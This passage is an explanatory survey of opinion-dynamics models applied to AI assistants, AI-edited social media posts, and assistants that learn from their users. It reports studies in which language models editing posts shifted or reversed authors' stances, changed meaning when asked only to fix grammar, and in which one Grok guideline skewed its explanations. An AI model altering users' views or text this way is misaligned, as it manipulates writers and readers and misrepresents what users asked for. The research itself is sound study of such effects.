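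If each resident posts in one round out of ten and λ is 0.3, residents without an assistant keep on average 81% of the differences within their town, because they hear so little from one another. With an assistant that answers whenever anyone asks, they keep 69%. The gap between the towns ends up at 49 points, as before. A constantly available assistant therefore has more effect in a quiet community than in a talkative one, where neighbours already supply a common influence.

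An assistant that agrees with everybody has the opposite effect. If it returns each user's original opinion, the weight users give it adds to their attachment to that opinion. Residents of a fully mixed town then act as if λ were 0.37 and keep 37% of their differences instead of 30%. The gap between the towns stays at 60 points.

### Several stubborn sources

Ghaderi and Srikant also prove that everyone's final opinion is a weighted average of the original opinions of only those people who have some attachment to their own. The weights for a particular person come from a random walk that starts at that person and follows the network's weights until it stops at somebody's original opinion. The weight on each original opinion is the chance that the walk stops there. If only one node in the network has any attachment, everyone therefore adopts its view, and lasting disagreement requires at least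 two attached nodes whose original opinions differ.

This can happen even when some people are less attached to their own views than others. Suppose half the residents of each town have a λ of 0.3 and the other half have no attachment, perhaps because they had never thought about the question. The towns then end 38 points apart instead of 49. The attached residents preserve some of the difference between towns even among the unattached, although the unattached residents of any one town all end up with the same opinion.

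The time to reach equilibrium depends on how many people the stubborn source reaches directly and how much weight they give it. Ghaderi and Srikant consider a network in which everyone is connected to everyone else and one fully stubborn person has the same weight as everyone else. In that network, the time grows in proportion to the population, because each listener gives the stubborn person a smaller share of attention as the population grows. An assistant keeps its share β however many users it has, so this source of delay doesn't apply to it.

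Opposed stubborn sources have a stronger effect when people meet one at a time. Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010), in *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, study a society in which ordinary people meet others at random moments and move part of the way towards the opinion of each person they meet. They also meet a few stubborn agents, who might be media sources or political parties. The paper proves that anyone influenced, directly or through others, by two stubborn agents with different opinions keeps changing their mind forever and never reaches lasting agreement with anybody else.

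Their simplest case has one ordinary person and two stubborn sources, one at 0% and the other at 100%. The person meets each source equally often and moves halfway towards its view every time. Over the long run, the person's opinion is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. The average is 50% however far the person moves at each meeting, but smaller moves make the opinion vary less. If the person moves only a tenth of the way each time, the standard deviation of their opinion over time falls from about 29 points to about 11.

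In a line of four people with stubborn agents at the two ends, again at 0% and 100%, the two in the middle fluctuate around long-run averages of 33% and 67%. Their averages differ because each is closer to a different stubborn agent. Acemoglu and colleagues show that in large societies that mix quickly and have relatively few links to stubborn agents, most people have nearly the same long-run average and variability. But they stress that people needn't approximately agree at any given moment. A survey on one day might find a wide spread of opinion, even if most people's average opinions over a year were nearly the same.

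Competition between assistants can therefore preserve disagreement among people if the assistants give different answers. If all the stubborn sources that reach a person have the same opinion, the person converges to it, so ten assistants that give the same answer have the same effect as one. The outcome also depends on who uses which assistant. If each of the two towns had its own assistant, one answering 30% and the other 70%, the towns would settle about 56 points apart, compared with 49 when they share one that answers 50%.

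In *Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays*, Singh, Moharir and Saharsrabudhe (2026) reach a related result for people who state yes-or-no opinions and remember only some of what others have said. A single bot with a fixed leaning raises everyone's long-run probability of saying yes if and only if its leaning toward yes is stronger than the level at which the population would have settled without it. The shape of the network affects how far people move but not in which direction. Several bots can cancel one another out, but unless they all match that level, this requires at least one bot on each side of it. It also requires a rather exact balance between their influence on different people, which rival assistants would be unlikely to achieve by accident.

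### When a stronger source unifies people less

In all the models so far, more reliance on a single common source brings groups closer together. That changes if people can stop listening to it.

In *Opinion dynamics under the influence of radical groups, charismatic leaders*, Hegselmann and Krause (2015) use a bounded-confidence model, in which people consider only opinions within a certain distance of their own. They add a constant signal that influences only people whose opinions are close enough to it. The signal may represent a radical group or a charismatic leader who counts as several people. They find that a more intense signal may have less effect.

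For example, suppose Dana thinks an event has a 56% chance and Eli thinks 74%. Each takes the plain average of their own estimate and all others within 20 points of it. A source's estimate is fixed at 90%, which is close enough to be included in Eli's average but not Dana's.

If the source counts as one person, Eli stays near 73% after one round, because Dana pulls him down about as strongly as the source pulls him up. Dana moves to 65%. After three rounds, Eli is at 78% and Dana is at 73%, which brings her within 20 points of the source, and both then converge to 90%. If the source counts as ten people, Eli jumps to 86% in the first round, while Dana again moves to 65%. Eli, her only link to the source, is now more than 20 points away from her, so no one else influences her and she stays at 65% permanently.

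*Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders*, an earlier short paper by Hegselmann on the same model, simulates 50 ordinary people and a group of radicals at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one run with five radicals and a confidence distance of 0.2, the chain of influence from the radicals to the rest broke in the fourth period. Many runs together showed a range of confidence distances in which a few radicals converted nobody, a somewhat larger group converted everybody, and a still larger group converted fewer people. Hegselmann warns that the exact boundaries may not be reliable because he ran each combination of settings only once, always from the same evenly spaced starting opinions. The two-person example suggests that the mechanism itself is sound.

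Hegselmann also let people's open-mindedness change. If people average both the opinions and the confidence distances of those they listen to, contact with a closed-minded source makes them more closed-minded too. Everyone then ends up with the radical opinion only if people start out much more open to distant views.

A similar puzzle arose in research on a model by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. It represents a person's culture as a list of features, such as language or religion, each with one of several possible traits. People sit on a grid, and the probability that two neighbours interact equals the share of features on which their traits match. When they interact, one copies a trait from the other. Neighbours with no traits in common never interact, so the grid can settle permanently into separate cultures even though every interaction makes two people more alike.

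González-Avella, Cosenza and Tucci, in *Nonequilibrium transition induced by mass media in a model for social influence*, added a mass-media message, which is a fixed list of traits. At each step, a person attends to the message with probability B and to a neighbour otherwise, and the same rule about common traits applies to both. The grid had 2,500 people, each with ten features, and each feature had 35 possible traits. Without the message, the population ended up with a single culture, which could be any of the possible ones. With B at 0.005, everyone adopted the culture of the message. Above a threshold of about 0.05, the population split into several cultures, and the number of cultures increased with B.

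Their explanation resembles the case of Dana and Eli. A strong message quickly converts everyone who shares something with it. These people then have little left in common with the rest and can no longer pass the message's traits on to them. A weak message leaves time for neighbours to spread its traits among themselves.

Peres and Fontanari later concluded that the threshold was a product of small grids. In *Mass media destabilizes the cultural homogeneous regime in Axelrod's model* (2009), they report that even an extremely weak message breaks up the single culture on very large grids. Their follow-up, *The media effect in Axelrod's model explained* (2011), explains the whole effect more simply. If there are F features with q traits each, a fraction (1 − 1/q)^F of the population shares nothing with the message at the start, and the message can never reach these people directly. In the grid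 of González-Avella and colleagues, this fraction is about 75%. These people can only pick up a trait that matches the message from their neighbours, and people who give more attention to the message give less to their neighbours.

The follow-up also shows that a population described as "diverse" in this literature can be almost uniform. Peres and Fontanari used five features with five traits each and counted separate cultural regions, which became more numerous as the message grew stronger. But the largest region always had the culture of the message and was bigger than all the others combined. Those other regions contained about three people each on average. According to the curve they fitted to their results, when people attend to the message 5% of the time, only about 0.2% of a very large population lies outside the largest region. Someone counting regions would conclude that uniformity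 had broken down, even though nearly everyone is the same by any ordinary measure of spread.

These models are a poor guide to assistants if an assistant can always find some common ground with its user. In *Effects of Mass Media action on the Axelrod Model with Social Influence*, Rodríguez and Moreno (2010) gave the media source a minimum chance of influencing anyone, describing this as clever media that always have something in common with their target. The source then drove even very diverse populations close to a single culture, though it was less effective at intermediate levels of diversity. Their model also had people copy the most common trait among several influences at once, so the minimum chance may not fully explain the difference from earlier work.

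An assistant is probably closer to this adaptable source than to a fixed broadcast. It answers the user's own question in the user's own language, and people can't screen out an answer they dislike before asking. They can still disregard the answer after reading it, or stop using the assistant. If those who disagree with the assistant most are the most likely to disregard its answers or stop using it, their β falls to zero and their differences from everyone else persist, as Dana's did.

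## Models in which AI rewrites what people say to each other

People who never ask an assistant for advice may still read posts that others wrote with its help. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered a tool that rewrote users' posts. X, formerly Twitter, lets readers ask its AI model, Grok, to explain a post. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Stratis Tsirtsis and colleagues measure how AI models change the opinions in posts. They then use a version of the Friedkin-Johnsen model to work out how such changes would affect opinions across a whole network.

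### What editing does to an opinion

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested nine language models from five families on human-written texts about 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. The models were told to improve an existing Twitter post or draft a new one from a one-sentence argument, while keeping the user's voice and meaning. Five classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with texts of known stance. An edit's bias is the text's score after the edit minus its score before.

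With a few exceptions, each model's edits leaned in one direction on each topic, and different model families tended to lean the same way. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), a summary by the same team, lists gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism among the positions the edits favoured. The edits went against atheism and the death penalty. The team suggests that the models lean the same way because their training data largely overlap.

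A model's bias when editing posts was only moderately correlated (0.41) with the opinion it gave when the researchers asked it directly. For example, the models gave favourable opinions of atheism but tended to make posts about it less favourable. Asking an assistant for its opinion is therefore an unreliable way to predict how it will change people's posts.

The main analysis leaves out edits that reversed the author's stance, because few people would publish a post that contradicts their own view. Such reversals were common for some models. The table shows how often they occurred in Twitter posts improved by gemma-3-12b-it, a small open model from Google, and by gpt-5.6-luna, the only proprietary model in the study.

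| Topic | gemma-3-12b-it: against → in favour | gemma-3-12b-it: in favour → against | gpt-5.6-luna: against → in favour | gpt-5.6-luna: in favour → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

On the first three topics, gpt-5.6-luna turned opponents into supporters about a quarter to a third as often as gemma-3-12b-it did. On atheism, it reversed few positions, mostly from support to opposition.

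The scores measure how confident the classifiers are that a text is in favour, so a plainer statement of the same opinion can get a more extreme score. In one post, the author worries about becoming a vicar. An edit that added a request for prayers lowered the post's atheism score from 0.23 to 0.06, although the author's religious views seem much the same in both versions. But plainer wording should make scores on both sides more extreme by about the same amount, so it wouldn't produce an overall lean. It also can't explain why one post had the hashtag "AbortionIsMurder" before editing and "ProChoice" after.

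AI help also changes how human readers see a writer. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political issues, with and without help from Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT. About 10,000 other people then rated the writers from their paragraphs, without knowing that AI might be involved. AI help changed the ratings on all 29 attributes, and no two models significantly changed the same attribute in opposite directions.

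The writers could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but did so only 23% of the time. They preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases. In a follow-up experiment, Röttger and colleagues told the AI to preserve the writer's stance, but this didn't significantly reduce the distortion.

Lighter editing may not solve the problem either. *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, July 2026) reported that LinkedIn is replacing its rewriting tool with one that proofreads posts without changing the user's voice. But *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that language models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when instructed to correct only the grammar.

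### The invisible neighbour

In the model that Tsirtsis and colleagues built, people keep part of their original opinion, as in the ordinary Friedkin-Johnsen model, but they see an edited version of everyone else's. The simplest form of the edit is

f(x) = m x + (1 − m)ν

Here x is the writer's opinion, ν is the opinion that the AI leaves unchanged, and m, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the writer's opinion that remains after the edit. If m is 0.9 and ν is 70%, an opinion of 50% reads as 52% and an opinion of 20% reads as 25%.

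Person i, whose original opinion is s_i, now averages these edited opinions:

x_i(t+1) = λ s_i + (1 − λ) × (weighted average of m x_j + (1 − m)ν over the neighbours j)

The term (1 − m)ν is the same for every neighbour. Because the weights on the neighbours sum to 1, averaging leaves that term as it is, and it can come out of the average:

x_i(t+1) = λ s_i + (1 − λ) × [(1 − m)ν + m × (weighted average of neighbours' opinions)]

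This is the same rule as for the two towns with a stubborn assistant, where ν is the assistant's answer and 1 − m is reliance (β). An AI that moves every post a tenth of the way towards 70% therefore has the same effect as an assistant that always answers 70% and supplies a tenth of everyone's social influence. The paper calls the AI an "invisible neighbor" because it acts like an extra contact whose opinion never changes. Users don't choose this contact or see it in their list of friends.

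The same equation shows how repeated editing adds up. Suppose that everyone has the same λ and receives as much weight in total as they give, as happens when friends influence each other equally. The population's average then follows the same equation as a town's average did, with ν as the assistant's answer and 1 − m as β. If s̄ is the average original opinion and x̄ the average once opinions have settled, the shift is

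x̄ − s̄ = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × (1 − m)(ν − s̄)

The last part, (1 − m)(ν − s̄), is the one-off bias, the average change if the AI edited everyone's original opinion once and people did not influence each other. The fraction in front of it is the amplification factor, which is 0.7/0.37, or about 1.9, when λ is 0.3 and m is 0.9.

If the population starts at 50% and ν is 70%, the one-off bias is 2 points. In the first round, people give a weight of 0.7 to what they read, so the average rises by 1.4 points. In the second round, the AI edits posts that already reflect this rise, which brings the total increase to about 2.3 points. The average settles 3.8 points above where it started, the same shift as when the two towns used an assistant that answered 70%.

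The table shows other cases with the same starting average and the same ν:

| Attachment (λ) | Share of opinion that survives an edit (m) | One-off bias | Amplification factor | Final shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.2 points | 2.3 | 0.5 points |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 2 points | 1.9 | 3.8 points |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 10 points | 1.1 | 10.8 points |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2 points | 4.7 | 9.5 points |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 2 points | 0.6 | 1.3 points |

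The factor is largest for the weakest edits, so a high factor can come with a small shift. When people are strongly attached to their original opinions, the factor falls below 1, which means the network dampens the bias.

These figures are for an AI that edits every post. If it edits a random 60% of them, the effective reliance is 0.6 × (1 − m), or 0.06 when m is 0.9, and the final shift falls from 3.8 points to about 2.5.

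### A Twitter network of 81,306 people

Tsirtsis and colleagues replaced the straight-line edit in their simulations with curves estimated from gemma-3-12b-it's edits. They used a real Twitter network of 81,306 users and about 1.8 million follower connections. Users' original opinions clustered around 0.25 and 0.75, and in the main comparison a random 60% of users let the AI edit everything they posted.

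The average opinion moved in the direction of the AI's bias, by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was larger when users were less attached to their original opinions, and largest when they started almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side. Results were similar on networks from Facebook and Google Plus.

The figure of 8.9 is the maximum across many settings, so it is a poor guide to the typical case. In the straight-line model, the factor can't exceed (1 − λ)/λ, which is about 2.3 at a λ of 0.3 and reaches 8.9 only when λ is about 0.1. This limit doesn't strictly apply to the simulation, because its edits don't follow a straight line and some Twitter users have far more influence than others. The simulated AI was also one of the more biased in the study, and a network that used gpt-5.6-luna would probably shift less.

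No experiment has yet tested these predictions on a real platform, and the researchers call for a large one. There is evidence that readers respond to the edited text, which is one step in the process. Röttger and colleagues found that AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further, on a 100-point scale, than paragraphs people had written alone. The difference was 2.9 points for the paragraphs that AI had distorted most and was not significant for those it had distorted least.

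### How one guideline changed Grok's explanations

A platform can change the direction of the bias through the instructions it gives the AI. To test this, Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated X's "Explain this post" feature from X's published instructions. They used Grok to explain 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. Grok explained each post five times, with three claims per explanation, for a total of 1,170 claims. Another AI model, gpt-5.4, classified each claim as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral.

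Of Grok's claims about pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post's stance and 10% opposed it. Of its claims about pro-life posts, most supported the post's stance and 4% opposed it. After allowing for repeated claims about the same post, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a 95% interval of 9 to 38 points.

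X's instructions contain four guidelines for a good explanation. The researchers removed them one at a time and found that one accounted for most of the difference. Under that guideline, Grok should give "truthful and based insights" and challenge mainstream narratives "if necessary", while remaining objective. Including it increased the gap in support by an estimated 20 points, with an interval of 11 to 28. Without it, the remaining bias was not statistically significant.

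The audit covers one topic and uses posts from 2016, so it provides little evidence about Grok's explanations in general. But it is good evidence that a single sentence of instructions can change what an AI tells readers about a contested subject. A platform can make such a change for all its users at once. According to the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026), neither the European Union's AI Act nor its Digital Services Act directly addresses this kind of influence.

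Grok's explanations favoured the pro-life side, but the models that edited posts about abortion mostly favoured the pro-choice side. Similar training data therefore don't guarantee that finished products will lean the same way. Someone who reads AI-edited posts and then asks Grok to explain them could be influenced in opposite directions.

### Moving the average and shrinking the spread

Tsirtsis and colleagues show that the average opinion moved, but they don't report whether opinions became more alike. Similarly, *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (2025) derives limits on the power of outside sources but leaves their effect on polarisation for future research.

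The straight-line model narrows the gap between the two towns, just as the stubborn assistant did, whatever the value of ν. An AI with no overall bias could therefore still make opinions more alike. The amount of homogenisation depends on m, so the bias that the paper measured can't show how much to expect.

The model assumes that m is below 1, so every edit brings opinions closer together. Actual edits may not do this. Röttger and colleagues found that readers judged writers' political opinions to be 4.5 points more extreme, on a 100-point scale, when AI had helped the writers. If edits make both sides' opinions more extreme, m is above 1 and the prediction reverses. For example, if the AI moves the average post in each town 1.5 points further from the middle, from 20% to 18.5% and from 80% to 81.5%, then m is 1.05 and the gap between the towns grows from 60 points to 68.

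Some evidence also supports homogenisation. In an experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, extensive use of a language model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question. Readers in the study by Röttger and colleagues rated AI-assisted paragraphs as more similar to one another on 22 of the 29 attributes. But many of those attributes concern style or personality, and two people can sound equally confident while holding opposite views. Whether AI editing brings opinions closer together or drives them apart probably depends on the topic and the task.

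Summaries are more likely to hide disagreement. Araújo (2026), in *Response-Aware Coarse-Graining in Summary-Mediated Opinion Dynamics*, models people who move towards opinions near their own and away from very distant ones. When two opposed groups read each other's posts directly, they move further apart. If they also read an AI summary that gives only the average of all the posts, the summary pulls them towards the middle. In one example, where repulsion is 40% as strong as attraction, the groups start to converge once the summary supplies more than about 29% of the influence on them. The summary can have this effect even when it reports the average exactly. Araújo has not fitted the model to data on real people.

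All these models also take the network as given. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) points out that most earlier research studies people who are already talking to each other and does not address how AI affects who talks to whom. If AI makes conversations across political lines easier, groups that used to ignore each other may start to influence each other. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, this influence narrows the gap between their opinions.

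### Edited posts and private advice

Although the invisible neighbour and a stubborn assistant have the same equation, researchers would have to measure their influence differently. They can estimate 1 − m for edited posts by comparing texts before and after an edit, but to estimate β for private advice, they need to know how far people's opinions move after a conversation. Measurements of editing can't supply β, because an AI that barely changes the posts it edits might still be very persuasive when someone asks it a question.

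An edited post influences readers only through the weight they already give its author, so it would not affect someone with no contacts, whereas a private assistant can influence that person directly. Writing with AI can change the writer's mind as well as the reader's. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant favoured one side moved towards that side in a survey afterwards. The model by Tsirtsis and colleagues omits this effect on the writer, because an edit changes only what other people see.

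Araújo shows that when everyone reads the same AI summary, an error in it persists in the population's average opinion, while independent errors in personalised summaries largely cancel out. An assistant that overstates a risk to some users and understates it to others would therefore move the average much less than one that gives everyone the same wrong figure.

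## Models in which the assistant learns from the people it advises

Most of the models so far treat the assistant as a stubborn node. This approximation fails over several years, because companies train new versions partly on what people wrote to the old ones and which answers they preferred.

In the DeGroot example, the assistant learned from its users with a learning weight (γ), but it started with its own opinion, and learning only diluted that opinion. Learning also lets the assistant pass views between people who have never met, so where opinions end up depends on whose views it picks up and how quickly. Users may get their own earlier views back in its answers and mistake them for new evidence.

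### Pooling what users know

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an assistant of this kind to the DeGroot model. (Daron Acemoglu also co-wrote the 2010 study of people caught between two stubborn sources.) The assistant starts with no opinion, and its first answer is an average of its users' starting opinions. After that, the assistant's answer a and each user's opinion x_i change as follows:

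a(t+1) = (1 − γ) a(t) + γ × (training average of users' opinions at round t)

x_i(t+1) = β_i a(t) + (1 − β_i) × (weighted average of neighbours' opinions at round t)

Some users may count for more than others in the training average, for instance because they post more or the company chooses to favour them. The paper measures updating speed by ρ = 1 − γ, so a low ρ means fast updating.

As in Golub and Jackson's model, each person's starting opinion is the truth plus an independent error. These opinions are equally reliable, so their plain average is the best available estimate of the truth. Acemoglu and colleagues call the distance between this average and the final consensus the learning gap. An assistant improves learning if the gap is smaller with it than without it.

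Most of the paper's results concern two groups, called islands. Suppose two-thirds of a population belong to a majority whose opinions average 30%, and the rest belong to a minority whose opinions average 60%. The average across the whole population is 40%. Two people from the same group are five times as likely to be connected as two people from different groups, and the paper measures homophily by this ratio. A typical member of the majority then gives 91% of their social weight to their own group, and a typical member of the minority gives 71%. Without an assistant, everyone ends up at 37.2%, a learning gap of 2.8 points, because the majority's influence exceeds its share of the population.

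The table shows the final consensus that the paper's equations give for these invented groups when everyone has a reliance of 0.05. Ideally, the consensus would be 40%.

| Training weight on the majority | Slow updating (γ = 0.001) | Medium (γ = 0.05) | Fast (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50.8% | 44.6% | 39.0% |
| 67%, its share of the population | 40.0% | 38.7% | 37.6% |
| 90% | 33.1% | 35.0% | 36.7% |

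When reliance is equal, the long-run influence of the assistant's first answer is still β/(β + γ), but that answer is now a survey of users taken before they influenced one another. An assistant that learns slowly keeps repeating that answer, so the result is excellent if the survey was fair and bad if it was skewed. If the assistant learns quickly, it soon replaces the survey with opinions that users have already passed around, and the consensus ends up close to where it would have been anyway.

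Slow learning looked harmful in the DeGroot example because it gave the assistant's own error nearly all the influence. Here it can be nearly ideal because the assistant is assumed to have no error of its own. That assumption is generous, because the first version of a real assistant learned from text whose writers had been reading one another for decades, so even a fair average of that text isn't an average of independent opinions.

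As the groups approach complete separation, the majority's influence without an assistant rises towards 80% in this example, or in general towards π²/(π² + 1), where the majority is π times the size of the minority. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when both groups rely on the assistant equally, giving the majority any training weight above that level makes the consensus less accurate, and that the damage grows with homophily.

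Favouring the minority in training can narrow or widen the learning gap. When the majority gets 45% of the training weight, γ is 0.05 and the groups mix almost freely (a homophily of 1.1), there is little to correct, and the assistant increases the gap from 0.2 points to 3.2. At a homophily of 5, it reduces the gap from 2.8 points to 2.2. At 100, it overcorrects again and increases the gap from 3.9 points to 4.8. A company that tried to compensate for an underrepresented group would therefore need a good estimate of how separate the groups are.

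### Why fast updating is a problem

Companies don't know exactly how separated social groups are or how much each group relies on their assistant. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore look for training weights that reduce the learning gap across a whole range of homophily values and for every possible combination of reliance in the two groups. Their main result is that, for ranges that include strong separation, such weights exist only if the assistant updates slowly enough. Their proof rules out any γ of 0.5 or more. For a majority twice the size of the minority and a homophily between 5 and 50, the threshold calculated from their formulas is only about 0.016.

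For example, when homophily is 50 and γ is 0.5, the right training weight depends on who uses the assistant. If the majority barely uses it, the majority's views reach the minority through the assistant, but the minority's views barely reach the majority. The assistant then improves the consensus only if the majority gets less than about 11% of the training weight. If the majority relies on the assistant completely and the minority doesn't use it at all, the minority's views strongly influence the majority. The majority then needs more than about 91% of the training weight for the consensus to improve, so no single weight works in both cases.

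The theorem depends on these lopsided cases. When both groups rely on the assistant equally, the same equations imply that training in proportion to population improves the consensus at any speed, as the middle row of the table shows. The paper's appendix also proves that some range of training weights helps whenever homophily and reliance are fixed and known. Fast updating is therefore dangerous in this model mainly because the company doesn't know who relies on its assistant, though it could presumably learn much of this.

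### One assistant or several specialised ones

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single assistant with specialised sources, such as local newspapers or AI models that learn from one community. This version of the model has two topics, and each group has first-hand information about only one of them. Each specialised source learns about its topic from the informed group alone, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. They prove that these sources improve learning on both topics compared with having none. If a single assistant replaces them, learning gets worse on at least one topic.

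The single assistant does worse than specialised sources because it uses the same training weights for every topic. If those weights give the first group 70% of the influence over the consensus, the consensus contains 70% of what that group knows about its own topic but only 30% of what the second group knows about its own. The two shortfalls, 30% and 70%, add up to 100% whatever the weights are, but they add up to less with specialised sources.

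This argument assumes that one assistant can't give nurses more weight on medicine and farmers more weight on crops, but a company might well train one that does. The model also gives people with no information a starting belief of zero and averages it in as if it were an opinion, which exaggerates the harm of consulting the wrong group.

These results cannot show whether an assistant homogenises opinions, because the network meets the conditions for consensus in the DeGroot model and everyone ends up with the same opinion with or without an assistant. The paper measures only how accurate that opinion is. An assistant can still change how soon people agree. At a homophily of 50, the difference between the two groups' averages takes about 14 rounds to halve without an assistant and about 7 with one, at a reliance of 0.05.

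### Mistaking one's own opinion for new evidence

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) ask whether feedback between an assistant and its users can make a false belief permanent, an outcome they call lock-in. Their model has one assistant and N − 1 users who never talk to one another, so users can influence each other only through their private channels with the assistant.

Each user keeps making new, imperfect observations of some unknown quantity. Users combine evidence by Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to more precise evidence. A user's confidence is the total precision of the evidence they have counted. In every round, users report their beliefs to the assistant, which combines the reports and sends the result back to everyone. Users treat this result as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier reports, so they double-count evidence,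 as in the persuasion bias that DeMarzo and colleagues described.

Both sides can discount what they hear. Call the users' trust in the assistant u and the assistant's trust in each user v. (The paper writes both as λ, but they have nothing to do with attachment.) A trust of 0.5 means that the listener counts the speaker's confidence at half its stated value. The two kinds of confidence then change as follows:

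user's confidence at t+1 = own evidence so far + u × (assistant's confidence at t)

assistant's confidence at t+1 = own evidence so far + v × (sum of all users' confidence at t)

Each unit of the assistant's confidence adds u to the confidence of each user in the next round. One round later, the assistant learns from N − 1 users and adds v × u to its own confidence for each of them. The original unit has then returned as (N − 1)uv units, even though these reflect no new information.

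If (N − 1)uv is below 1, old evidence fades, new observations outweigh it, and everyone's belief approaches the truth. If it is above 1, the recycled evidence grows exponentially while new observations arrive at a steady rate, so the new observations eventually make no difference. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then has no chance of converging to exactly the right answer. They also ran 15 simulations at each of several values of (N − 1)uv. At 0.9, beliefs converged to the truth, and at 1.1, every simulation settled on a false value.

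The required trust can look very low. With 101 agents, 100 of them users, the condition is 100uv > 1, so a trust of just over 0.1 on each side is enough. If both trust values are 0.11, the weight of old evidence grows by 21% every two rounds, and after 100 rounds it is almost 14,000 times what it should be. If both are 0.09, only 12% of the weight is left after 20 rounds.

But "false" here means "not exactly true", and the error may be tiny. In the example with a trust of 0.11, the frozen belief is in effect an average of more than a thousand observations by different people. If a single observation is typically off by 10 points and the errors are independent, the group's belief is off by about 0.3 points. Lock-in does more harm when the early observations share an error that later ones would have corrected, or when the facts change. The model doesn't cover changing facts, because the quantity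 being estimated stays fixed. If that quantity were the share of a city's buses that are electric, a group with enormous confidence in last year's figure would ignore this year's purchases.

Even a billion users may not be enough to meet the condition. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust each voice less as a group grows, so a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. If the assistant divides a fixed amount of trust, V, among its users, then v = V/(N − 1) and the condition becomes uV > 1, regardless of the number of users. In a DeGroot network, each node's weights sum to 1, so neither u nor V could exceed 1 and confidence could not grow without bound. The theorem therefore depends on trust that can add up without limit instead of being divided into shares.

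The model also leaves out forces that could break the feedback loop. Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking by people and abilities that AI models acquire independently of humans, and they consider it an open question how these interact with it.

As a test of homogenisation, the model has the same weakness as the previous one. Even without the assistant, the users would eventually agree, because each would approach the truth as their observations accumulated. The assistant makes them agree sooner and can make them agree on the wrong value.

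### Accurate predictions that make people alike

*Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops* (Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner, 2026) models a platform that predicts each user's opinion and shows them content to match. An assistant that remembers its users and adapts to them would behave similarly. The paper builds on the Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which people disagree permanently, so its model can show whether a learning system reduces the final spread of opinions.

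Each period has three steps. First, the platform's prediction influences the user's opinion. If b is the weight of the platform and f_i its prediction for person i, then i starts the period with

(1 − b) × (original opinion) + b × f_i

Next, people talk to one another under the ordinary Friedkin-Johnsen rule, with this starting opinion in place of the original one. Finally, the platform observes everyone's new opinion and uses it for the next round of predictions. In the main version, the predictions are perfect, so each f_i is person i's latest opinion.

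Showing people their own latest opinion can change what they believe, because that opinion already includes their friends' influence. The platform makes it part of the next period's starting point, and the friends then influence it again. Each time, people's attachment to their original opinion weakens a little.

If one period of conversation leaves a share k of some difference between people, the share D that survives in the long run must satisfy D = k[(1 − b) + bD], which gives

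D = k(1 − b) / (1 − kb)

The table applies this to the two towns from the Friedkin-Johnsen example, with λ = 0.3. The towns start 60 points apart, and residents of each town give the other town a weight of 0.001.

| Weight of the platform (b) | Share of differences within a town that survives | Final gap between the towns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 59.7 points |
| 0.5 | 18% | 59.4 points |
| 0.9 | 4% | 57.3 points |
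| 0.99 | 0.4% | 40.9 points |

The predictive platform makes people more like those they already talk to, but it barely reduces the differences between groups that ignore each other until b is very close to 1. An assistant that gave everyone the same answer instead narrowed the gap between the towns and left differences within each town unchanged.

Wu and colleagues prove that the variance of opinions falls as b rises, in networks where everyone has the same number of contacts and the same susceptibility to influence. The average opinion does not change. Opinions reach full consensus only as b approaches 1, and the closer b is to 1, the more rounds of retraining the process takes. If b were 0.9, people would take nine-tenths of their starting opinion from a platform, which is hard to believe for views on abortion, though perhaps less so for the choice of a restaurant.

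The result also depends on whose influence the platform replaces. In this model, the platform takes all its weight from the user's original opinion. If an assistant instead repeated users' current opinions back to them and took a tenth of the weight they had given their neighbours, about 32% of the differences within a town would survive, slightly more than the 30% without the assistant. An assistant that agrees with its users may therefore make them more alike if it replaces some of the influence of their original opinions, but less alike if it replaces some of their neighbours' influence.

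Real platforms lack data on many people and have to guess. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus*, an article for general readers by two members of the team, describes a shopper who looks at five products and then buys a laptop. That purchase may influence a stranger who looks at the same five products the next day, because the platform may recommend the laptop to them.

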